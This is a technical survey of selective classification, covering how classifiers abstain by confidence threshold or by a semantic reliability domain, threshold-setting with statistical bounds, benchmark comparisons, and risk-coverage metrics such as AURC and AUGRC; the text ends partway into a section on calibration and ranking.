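# Selective classification: abstaining by confidence threshold or by semantic description of the input

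## What selective classification is and two ways to decide when to abstain

Selective classification is a form of machine learning in which a classifier may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, including those it will probably get wrong. A *selective classifier* pairs a classifier with a rule that determines, for each input, whether to give the prediction or abstain. Researchers also call this classification with a reject option, selective prediction, or learning with abstention. It aims to lower the error rate among the answers people act on by giving fewer answers. This suits work such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong label can do far more harm than a missing one.

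Under the standard rule, a model abstains when its confidence in its prediction is low. An alternative is to describe each input in terms a person can check, such as rain, darkness or image quality, and to predict only on kinds of input where the model's measured error rate is acceptable. The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same image, and they fail for different reasons.

### Coverage and selective risk

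Let f be the classifier, a function from an input x to a label, and let g be the selection rule, a function from an input to 1 or 0. Where g(x) = 1 the system outputs f(x), and where g(x) = 0 it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, characterise the pair (f, g) by two quantities:

- coverage = E[g(x)]
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

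Here E is the average over the input distribution, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how bad a mistake is. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a prediction. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, *selective risk* is the error rate among those predictions. The formula also allows other losses, such as one that counts a missed tumour more heavily than a false alarm, which a hospital might prefer.

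Without the division by coverage, a designer could improve the figure simply by having the system answer less. For example, a system that answers 10 of 100 inputs and gets 5 wrong makes only 5 errors per 100 inputs, but its selective risk is 50%.

Both quantities are averages over an unknown distribution, so designers estimate them from a *calibration set* of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use to set thresholds or estimate error rates. Training examples are unsuitable because a network can fit them almost perfectly and still make mistakes on new ones. The estimates apply to new inputs only to the extent that those inputs resemble the calibration set.

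When a classifier abstains, the case usually passes to someone or something else. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, have a human expert take it over. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, adds the options of using a more powerful model or collecting more data, and gives the examples of a radiologist who reviews an unclear tumour and an analyst who decides a borderline loan. A system can also keep the rejected prediction, as in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, where it becomes a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver, who must then respond quickly.

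Selective risk excludes errors made after the model hands a case to an expert. These cases are likely to be harder than average, and if the expert often gets them wrong, the combined system's error rate can be much higher than the selective risk.

### Ten predictions

Suppose that a classifier makes ten predictions, with confidence .99, .97, .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60 and .55, and that the ones at .95, .70 and .55 are wrong. A *confidence score* is a number that a program computes from the model's outputs or internal features, and it serves to rank predictions from most to least trusted. The *threshold* is the score below which the classifier abstains. Moving the threshold down the list gives these results:

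| Threshold | Predictions given | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .97 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| .95 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| .90 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| .80 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| .70 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| .60 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. With coverage on the horizontal axis, the curve for this example lies at zero as far as 20%, leaps to 33% at 30%, and then slides down to 14% at 70% as correct predictions dilute the one error. It jumps again to 25% at 80%, dips slightly, and ends at 30%. The classifier f alone fixes that right-hand end, which is its error rate with no abstention at all. The selection rule affects only the path that leads there. (El-Yaniv and Wiener draw the same curve with the axes exchanged, which can confuse a reader who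 moves between papers.)

Most of the curve's odd shape comes from the error at .95. If that prediction were correct and the one at .60 were wrong instead, the classifier would still make three errors in ten, with the same scores. But the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage, then climb through 12.5% and 22% to the same 30%. In the original order, the confident error is in the accepted set at every threshold of .95 or below, and it raises the selective risk most when that set is smallest. Raising the threshold from .80 to .95 out of caution would therefore more than double the selective risk, from one error in seven accepted answers to one in three.

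Ten predictions are too few to set a threshold. A classifier that got half of its most confident predictions wrong would still get two out of two right a quarter of the time, so the zero in the top row is weak evidence of a low error rate.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the coverage

A designer can limit selective risk and maximize coverage within that limit, which makes sense when a regulator or a client has named a tolerable error rate. She can also set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk, which El-Yaniv and Wiener note makes sense when a human expert with limited time must handle the rejected cases. They take both formulations from work by Pietraszek in 2005.

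In the ten-prediction example, a risk limit of 15% gives a threshold of .80 and coverage of 70%. Tightening the limit to 10% leaves only thresholds above .95, and coverage falls to 20%, because every threshold in between accepts the confident error. If instead the expert can take at most five cases in ten, coverage must be at least 50%. The best threshold is again .80, and the expert receives three cases. Answering more cases than required lowers the risk here, which could not happen if the scores ranked the predictions correctly.

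Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the two problems have the same kind of solution as a third, which assigns an explicit loss to each abstention. The solution depends on the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of the classifier's prediction given the input x. A designer who knew r(x) would answer when it was below a cutoff, abstain when it was above, and if necessary toss a weighted coin for inputs exactly at the cutoff. The choice between fixing the risk and fixing the coverage changes only where the cutoff lies.

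In practice, r(x) is unknown, so a selection rule needs a proxy for it. That proxy can come from the model's confidence or from a semantic description of the input.

### The model's own confidence

A typical neural classifier outputs one positive number for each class, and the numbers sum to 1. The highest is the *softmax response*, the simplest confidence score. It can be useful even if it is a poor estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct, because a threshold rule uses only how it ranks the predictions.

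Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that erred on about 6.5% of the validation images. They split those images at random into two halves of roughly 5,000. An algorithm used one half, the calibration set, to choose a threshold for a given risk limit, and the other half served as the test set. (They call the calibration half a "training set" because it trains the selection rule, but the network never learned from it.) With a limit of 5%, the selective classifier answered 96% of the test images and erred on 4.9% of those. With a limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% and erred on 0.92%. Coverage fell by about three percentage points when the limit dropped from 5% to 4%, and by about six when it dropped from 2% to 1%.

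The method is convenient because it needs no information about the images beyond the network's output. But it provides no description of the fifth of the images on which it abstained. They may have been blurred, oddly cropped, or unlike anything in training, and an operator would have to inspect them to find out.

### A semantic description with a measured error rate

A *semantic description* of an input is a set of attribute values that a person can name and check, such as rain, night, or a clean lens. A *reliability domain* is a set of inputs, defined by a semantic description, on which someone has measured the classifier's error rate and judged it acceptable. Under the selection rule, the classifier answers on inputs in the domain and abstains on all others.

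Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a calibration set of 2,000 photographs. It gets 12 of the 1,200 dry daylight photographs wrong (1%), 8 of the 400 taken in rain by day (2%), 15 of the 300 from dry nights (5%), and 12 of the 100 from rainy nights (12%). If the designer accepts conditions with error rates up to 2%, the reliability domain consists of all daylight conditions, wet or dry. Coverage is then 80% and selective risk is 1.25%, compared with an error rate of 2.35% with no abstention. At run time, the system decides whether to abstain by checking only whether it is day, without using the softmax response.

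The error rate of a region is the average of r(x) over that region, and anyone can reproduce it by counting errors. But the method assigns every input in the region the same error rate, so in sunny weather a sign half hidden by a branch gets the same trust as a clear one. The rule also throws away the 88 correct predictions out of 100 on rainy nights. A confidence score varies from one input to the next, so it could in principle separate those 88 from the 12 errors.

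Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output, from a separated rejector, which filters inputs before the classifier runs. They say a separated rejector makes it clear why a prediction was withheld, but typically serves only for novelty rejection, meaning abstention on inputs unlike the training data, because it cannot use the classifier's mistakes. A reliability domain also works as a separate filter at run time, but the classifier's mistakes on the calibration set determined its borders, so it can also exclude familiar conditions in which the classifier does badly.

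The same approach can be applied to language tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that reads a text about coin flips and must work out whether heads or tails ends up on top. Texts with more than two flips are out of domain. The number of flips is a semantic attribute because any reader can count them. To turn the permitted range into a reliability domain, someone would have to measure the error rate on texts with one and two flips and find it low enough.

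### Other names for a reliability domain

The closest established idea is the *operational design domain* (ODD) of automated driving, the conditions under which a system's makers specify that it works. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises OpenODD, a standard for writing these specifications, which sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (such as vehicles and pedestrians). An ODD in OpenODD can be restrictive, excluding any conditions the text does not mention, or permissive, including them. The restrictive reading is more natural for a reliability domain, because there is no error rate for conditions missing from the calibration set.

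*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines an operational domain over attributes A1 to An as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute. The semantic description of a photograph is then a single tuple, such as (rain, night), and a reliability domain is a set of tuples with an error rate attached. If an attribute is continuous, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, the set is infinite and someone has to choose where to divide it.

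Only one of the two ideas includes an error rate. A manufacturer can validly specify that rainy nights belong to a car's ODD without having measured the car's error rate in those conditions.

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* uses "application domain" as a synonym for ODD. Chemists and materials scientists tend to write "domain of applicability", and some software engineers write "application scope". In safety engineering, an input inside the defined space is "in-ODD" or "in-domain", and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the system's architecture to ensure that the learned component receives only such inputs.

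*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) applies the idea to uncertainty estimates themselves, drawing semantic borders around the inputs on which an estimate is fit for use. To check the borders, it proposes that engineers collect concrete scenarios that clearly belong inside or outside them. If a scenario that belongs outside falls within the borders, the engineers have probably missed an attribute or set a limit badly.

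### From character recognition to deep networks

The reject option began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) dealt with characters corrupted by worn printing and by noise in the reading device. He gave a weight to each consequence of the system's decisions and minimised the expected loss. As an alternative, he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is the fixed-coverage problem. This problem is older than some later papers suppose. Franc and colleagues knew of no formal definition before their own, and El-Yaniv and Wiener trace it back only to 2005. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection under an optimal rule that requires full knowledge of the underlying probabilities.

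For the next forty years, most researchers added reject mechanisms to particular learning methods, usually with no guarantee about the resulting error. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the subject selective classification and asked what any method could achieve. They began with the noise-free case, in which some candidate classifier is always right. A learner can then achieve zero selective risk by abstaining whenever the candidates that fit the training data disagree about an input. With finitely many candidates, the share of inputs it must abstain on shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many, this is not guaranteed in general, and for linear classifiers they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error must abstain on everything.

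Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced deep networks to the field in 2017. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), later work includes SelectiveNet (2019), a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time, and methods that use a calibration set to bring any existing model to a desired accuracy. Selective prediction has since been extended to language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) poses the fixed-risk problem for them. It calls coverage "participation" and uses an uncertainty score instead of a confidence score, so the model answers when the score is low. *Knowing When to Quit* allows a model to abstain at any token of its reasoning instead of deciding once per input.

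## How abstention by confidence threshold works

Abstaining below a confidence threshold approximates a rule that Chow derived for an ideal system that knows the true probability of every class for every input. Real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, so a designer needs a score that ranks predictions well and a way to choose the threshold from labelled data.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs c. For an input x, let η be the true probability of the most likely class. A system that answers with this class is wrong with probability 1 − η, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − η. The cost of abstaining is c, whatever the true class is. The system should therefore

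- give the most likely class if η > 1 − c
- abstain if η < 1 − c

Predicting and abstaining have the same expected loss at η = 1 − c. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input minimizes the average loss, because the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on another.

If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the system answers only when η, the probability of the likeliest class, is above .9. If an abstention is more than half as bad as an error, a two-class system never abstains, since the likelier class always has a probability of at least .5. The system only needs to know whether η is above the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error (c = 0.2), the system answers whether η is .88 or .96, because both are above .8.

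The rule also determines how many errors each additional abstention prevents. If the designer lowers c slightly, the system would have got each newly rejected input wrong with a probability of almost exactly c. At c = 0.3, rejecting another 1,000 inputs prevents about 300 errors, but at c = 0.02 it prevents about 20. Chow published this relation in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) concludes from it that abstention helps most at first and less and less as the desired error rate falls. Geifman and El-Yaniv's results on CIFAR-10 fit the pattern: cutting the risk limit from 2% to 1% reduced coverage by about three times as much as cutting it from 6% to 5%.

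### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule is optimal only when η is known, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing η is impossible in practice. The usual substitute is the classifier's estimate of η. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are significantly wrong. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), good estimates are especially hard to get from deep networks.

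Inaccurate confidence estimates are easy to repair only if they still rank inputs correctly. Suppose that c, the loss from abstaining, is 0.1, and a network outputs .92 for a group of inputs that it classifies correctly 80% of the time. Under Chow's rule, applied to the output, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. If the network overstates all its probabilities but ranks them correctly, the designer can use labelled calibration data to find roughly the output at which true accuracy reaches 90%, and raise the threshold to that point. But if an input with η = .99 gets an output of .85 and an input with η = .60 gets .95, changing the threshold can't correct the ranking, because any threshold that accepts the first prediction also accepts the second.

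*Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on answering questions about video and sound, distinguishes two meanings of "calibrated". Under strong calibration, each input's score equals the probability that its prediction is correct, which makes thresholding the softmax response optimal. The more common, weaker kind requires only that a fraction p of the predictions with score p are correct. A classifier with 90% accuracy could meet the weaker requirement by giving every input a score of 0.9, but no threshold could then separate its errors from its correct predictions.

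The rule also needs a value for c. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this value is hard to choose when abstaining means disengaging an autopilot, and they limit the error rate instead.

### Scores from a single network

The last layer of a neural classifier produces a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into the class probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

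Softmax response keeps only the largest p_i. Other scores use more of the output, and they can put the same predictions in a different order. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images that a network puts in the same class, with probabilities (.60, .39, .01) for image A and (.55, .23, .22) for image B:

| Score | What it measures | Image A | Image B | More trusted |
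|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | largest probability | .60 | .55 | A |
| Probability margin | largest minus second largest | .21 | .32 | B |
| Logit margin | largest logit minus second largest | 0.43 | 0.87 | B |
| Entropy | spread over all classes, −Σ p ln p | 0.72 | 1.00 | A |

Low entropy means high confidence, so a program that uses entropy as a score reverses its sign. The margins rank B first because its second most likely class has a low probability. Entropy ranks A first because the network gives one of the three classes almost no probability, even though it splits the rest between the other two. With only two classes, all of these scores rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the larger probability and rises or falls with it.

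*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) lists several more scores of this kind, including the largest logit. The largest logit contains information that the probabilities lack, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The paper also cites work by Cattelan and Silva in which a norm of the logits, a measure of their overall size, performed better than softmax response for some models.

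Designers can also adjust the probabilities before ranking them. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, usually chosen to correct overconfidence or underconfidence. This preserves the ranking when there are two classes, but can change it when there are more. With T = 0.5, for example, the softmax response becomes .70 for image A and .75 for image B, which reverses their order. *Knowing When to Answer* dismisses temperature scaling for selective prediction on the grounds that it preserves the ranking, but this argument holds only for two classes.

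In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax response works, but they offered suggestive evidence from a network that classifies handwritten digits. Among images the network had labelled "8", the neurons in the second-to-last layer that were active for this class responded much more strongly, on average, when the image really was an 8. Softmax response has remained the standard of comparison, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls it the canonical baseline for predicting failures.

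### Scores from several networks or several runs

Another approach, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times on the same input, switches off a random set of neurons each time, and treats high variance in the outputs as a sign of low confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that this and softmax response did almost equally well on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, softmax response had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout had more than 20%. Dropout is also slow because it can take hundreds of runs per prediction.

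An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Its confidence score can be the entropy of the combined output or the average of the networks' softmax responses. Ten networks take ten times as much training as one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) mentions a variant that needs less training because it combines snapshots of one network from different stages of its training. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) pairs a network with a "sidekick" that takes less computation, and reports significantly better selective classification for as little as 10% more computation.

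An ensemble may have lower selective risk just because it makes fewer mistakes, even if its confidence score is no better. Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier papers which suggest that fewer mistakes are the main benefit of ensembles, and that ensembles may not be essential for judging uncertainty. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants fewer errors at a given coverage, but it does matter to someone who has to keep an existing classifier and can change only the rule for abstaining.

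### Training a network to abstain

The scores described so far come from networks trained to answer every input. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained the classifier and the selection rule together. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer any five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who has to study all ten.

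SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head gives the class. The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system abstains if it is 0.5 or below. The auxiliary head classifies every input, but only during training. The training loss has three parts:

- the average loss of the prediction head, with each example weighted by its selection value, divided by the coverage
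- a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall below the target coverage
- the ordinary classification loss of the auxiliary head over all examples

Without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on part of the training set before it had learned useful low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong part.

On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 4.16% at 95% coverage, compared with 4.55% for softmax response on a conventionally trained network of the same design. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. This is a reduction of about a quarter, but it amounts to roughly 22 errors instead of 29 among the 7,000 answers on the 10,000-image test set. SelectiveNet also requires a separate training run for each target coverage.

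The selection head missed its coverage targets, too. A network trained for 70% coverage classified 77% of the test images. Softmax response missed by more when Geifman and El-Yaniv chose its threshold on the training images. It classified only 60% of the test images, presumably because a network is more confident on images it was trained on. Setting the threshold on fresh images solves the problem in both cases. These images don't need labels, because coverage depends only on the scores. With 5,000 of them, by the paper's formula, the true coverage is within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

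Deep Gamblers, a method from the same year, adds an extra class that stands for abstention. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that networks trained with either a selection head or this extra class perform better if the designer discards that selection mechanism and thresholds the softmax response instead. Training for abstention may therefore produce a better classifier without producing a better way to decide when to abstain.

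### The 2017 threshold algorithm

Any of these scores still needs a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm of 2017 takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled calibration examples, a risk limit r* and a tolerated probability of failure δ. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Use the score of the middle example as a trial threshold, and accept every example with that score or a higher one.
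3. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway through the examples that remain on that side. Otherwise, try a higher one in the same way.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 calibration examples this takes 13 rounds, because each round halves the range that is left.

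Step 3 is necessary because the accepted calibration examples may contain fewer errors than usual by luck. If the classifier gets k of n accepted examples wrong, the algorithm finds the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. If the true error rate were higher than b, the probability of a result this good would be below δ. Statisticians call b the Clopper–Pearson upper limit.

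When there are no errors, the left side of the equation is (1 − b)^n, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 500 accepted examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.6%. So even with no errors in 500 examples, we can't conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%. One error in 500 raises the bound to about 0.9%, and five errors raise it to about 2.1%, roughly twice the observed rate of 1%.

### Correcting for the number of thresholds

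These figures assume that the designer chose a single threshold before seeing the data. Searching over many thresholds raises the chance that the bound fails for at least one of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of rounds in the search, which keeps the total probability of failure at or below δ. With 13 rounds, δ = 0.05 becomes about 0.004, and the bound for 500 examples without an error rises from 0.6% to 1.1%.

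Their proof assumes each trial threshold is fixed in advance, although in a binary search each one depends on the errors found at the one before. Dividing δ by the number of rounds is still enough if the true error rate never increases as the threshold rises. If the classifier makes many errors at very high confidence, the error rate may rise with the threshold, and a cautious designer would correct for every threshold the search could have reached. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, do this by dividing δ by the number of calibration examples. With 5,000 calibration examples, the bound on the true error rate becomes 2.3% when 500 accepted examples contain no errors.

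That correction can be stricter than necessary. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on abstention in language models, notes that neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same examples, so their failures are far from independent. It proposes testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first one that fails. Because the order doesn't depend on the labels, each test along a single path can use the full δ. But the strictest thresholds accept so few examples that the first test could fail for that reason alone, so the method starts from several points and divides δ among them.

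*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) measures how much the chosen threshold can change when the calibration data change slightly. It derives a bound on the selective error rate from this stability, without assuming any particular distribution.

### What the guarantee costs

Geifman and El-Yaniv had plenty of calibration data, and their bounds were close to the error rates they observed. Their best-known result is on ImageNet, where they used a ResNet-50 network, about 25,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With an error limit of 2%, the system answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong, a result they called unprecedented at the time. When only the network's first guess counted, the system answered 26% of the images at the same limit.

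When the calibration set is small, a classifier must abstain much more often to keep the guarantee. With 200 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, Zhou and Wang needed 73 accepted examples without an error to certify a 10% error limit, and 149 to certify a 5% limit. In one of their simulations, a detector was wrong on 10% of all inputs, so it could have answered every input and stayed within a 10% limit, but the binomial bound allowed it to answer only 55% on average. With a 5% limit, coverage fell below 1%.

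A simpler practice is to skip the bound and choose the most lenient threshold at which the observed calibration error is within the limit. In Zhou and Wang's simulations with a 5% limit, the error rate on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how often the detector was wrong overall. This happens because the search tends to settle on a threshold where the calibration examples happened to contain few errors. With the binomial bound, none of the simulated trials exceeded the limit. On real data, in a task of recognising AI-generated images with a 20% limit, the uncorrected threshold gave 47% coverage but exceeded the limit in 44% of trials. The bound reduced coverage to 10%, and no trial exceeded the limit.

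All these guarantees assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Zhou and Wang ran a simulation with six groups of inputs that differed in their error rates and scores. When they mixed the groups before splitting the data, the binomial bound with a 10% limit never failed. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it failed in 27% of trials, above the tolerated rate of 10%. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only the average error rate over all accepted inputs, not the error rate on any one kind of input.

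### A comparison of 18 methods

Most papers on selective classification introduce a method and test it against a few others on a few datasets. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) found that no earlier comparison had included more than seven methods or ten datasets. It tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. The methods included softmax response, ensembles, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, networks trained to predict the classifier's errors, and several hybrids.

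For each dataset, they used 60% of the examples for training, 10% for calibration, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They set thresholds for seven target coverages between 70% and 99%. Because some datasets are much harder than others, they divided each method's selective error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. A value of 0 is perfect, and a value of 1 is no better than the trivial classifier. Three of the methods came out as follows:

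| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with average softmax response | .485 | .365 | .182 | .117 |
| Softmax response, one network | .488 | .363 | .197 | .127 |
| Regression on the classifier's loss | .544 | .529 | .256 | .256 |

The regression method trains a model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. With more than two classes, rejecting a further 29% of inputs did not reduce its relative error, so its score was almost useless for ranking inputs.

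The ensemble with average softmax response ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. They advise caution about claims that new methods are superior, since most of the differences vanish on a larger collection of datasets. The results in the table are a good reason for a designer to start with softmax response. It came very close to an ensemble of ten networks with a tenth of the training, and it works with an existing classifier.

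Pugnana and colleagues also applied the 2017 algorithm to 16 of the methods, with δ = 0.001 and four risk limits for each dataset. The most lenient limit was the error rate of the trivial classifier, and the strictest was a tenth of that. The methods mostly stayed within the lenient limits. At the strictest, the ensemble's error rate was on average about a third of the limit, but the regression method's was almost three times the limit. They report that the algorithm often fails when the limit is this strict.

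This seems to contradict the guarantee, but part of the explanation may be that the calibration sets were too small. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.001, the algorithm needs 917 accepted examples without an error to certify a limit of 1%, which few classifiers could achieve. If no threshold passes, the algorithm as published still returns the last one it tried, along with a bound above the limit. The guarantee applies to the bound, so a user who looks only at the threshold could easily miss the failure.

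The benchmark covers no text, audio or time series, and it uses only one network design per dataset and a single split of the data. Later comparisons have been narrower. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, for example, compares softmax response, entropy and the probability margin across five network families on the two CIFAR datasets.

### Measuring the whole risk-coverage curve

Pugnana and colleagues compared methods at fixed coverages. Many researchers prefer a single number that covers all thresholds, and the usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To compute it, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) does, sort the N predictions from most to least trusted, let R_k be the error rate among the first k, and take the average:

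AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Lower is better. If several predictions have exactly the same score, *ShiftGuard* uses the value expected from a random order within the tie.

The ten predictions in the earlier example, with errors in third, eighth and tenth place, have an AURC of .187. If the same three errors were in the last three places, which is the best possible order, the AURC would be .065. The difference of .122 is the *excess AURC*, which researchers introduced to separate the quality of the ranking from the accuracy of the classifier. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses a variant called relative AURC, which divides the excess by the gap between the AURCs of a random order and the best one. A random order has an expected AURC of .30, equal to the overall error rate, so the relative AURC is .52. The ranking is therefore about halfway between the best order and a random one.

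Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors at high confidence. An error in third place counts towards R₃ and every later R_k, and it counts most in the early ones, where the denominators are small. *UtilityBench* (2026) writes out the resulting weight of an error in place j:

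(1/N) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N)

In the ten-prediction example, the error in third place contributes .143 of the total of .187, and the other two errors together contribute .044. The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou and colleagues show that for large N an error's weight approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with a lower score, and that it grows without limit as G approaches 1. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

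As a result, a classifier can have a better AURC than another even though it makes more errors and ranks them less well. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy example of 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the errors | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction in the right order | 67% | 63% |
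| AURC | .324 | .256 |
| AUGRC | .13 | .19 |

B is less accurate and has a worse ranking, but its AURC is lower because A's most confident prediction is wrong.

Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, as a replacement. Selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted predictions. Generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones, so it is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly. AUGRC is the average generalized risk over all coverages. Under AUGRC, an error's weight falls in equal steps from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so an error at the top counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

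For large samples, AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of the accuracy a and the share s of correct-wrong pairs in the right order:

AUGRC = (1 − s) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The second term is what remains if the ranking is perfect, and the first is the price of a bad ranking. An increase in either a or s always lowers the total. The result is also the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence score. (Traub and colleagues describe a slightly different event, with twice this probability.)

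Leaving out the division by coverage is harmless here because the average includes all coverages, so no classifier is scored only at low ones. At a single threshold, a system could lower its generalized risk just by answering less often, so Traub and colleagues keep selective risk for that case.

To test whether the choice of measure matters in practice, they ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed on five of the six datasets. Both sets of rankings were stable across 500 random resamples of the test data, so the differences are unlikely to be noise.

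On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the abstention score of Deep Gamblers with an entropy score based on dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking but a worse AURC. Just four of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its curve. The researchers found ambiguous and mislabelled images among the most confident errors of both methods, so AURC may penalise a classifier most heavily for answers that were right.

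Confident errors still matter. A designer who plans to answer only the safest 30% of inputs would do better with classifier B in the table above, which makes no errors in its first three places, than with A, which makes one. If the operating point is known, the selective risk at that point is more informative than either area. Traub and colleagues also suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range of coverages.

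AURC is still commonly used, and many published rankings of confidence scores depend on it. The excess and relative versions have the same problem, since for a given classifier they only shift or rescale AURC. *UtilityBench* identifies another limitation, which is that two systems have the same AURC if their errors fall at the same places in the confidence ranking, even if one system's errors are far more harmful. AUGRC shares this limitation when it counts every error equally, but a designer who knows how harmful each error is can build that into the loss.

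## Confident errors and shifted data

A threshold can separate two predictions only if their scores differ. When a wrong answer and a right answer both score .95, every threshold accepts both or rejects both. Avoiding a confident error can therefore mean withholding many correct answers, as in the ten-prediction example.

The trade-off is similar on real data. *ShiftGuard* reports results for a network with 92.9% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. At 70% coverage, selecting predictions by softmax response left 43 errors. Reducing coverage to 50% removed 35 of those errors but also 1,965 correct answers, leaving 8 errors among the 5,000 most confident predictions.

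### Calibration and ranking

Better calibration does not necessarily improve ranking, which is how reliably errors score below correct answers. Calibration only requires scores to match accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the predictions with a score of .9 are correct.

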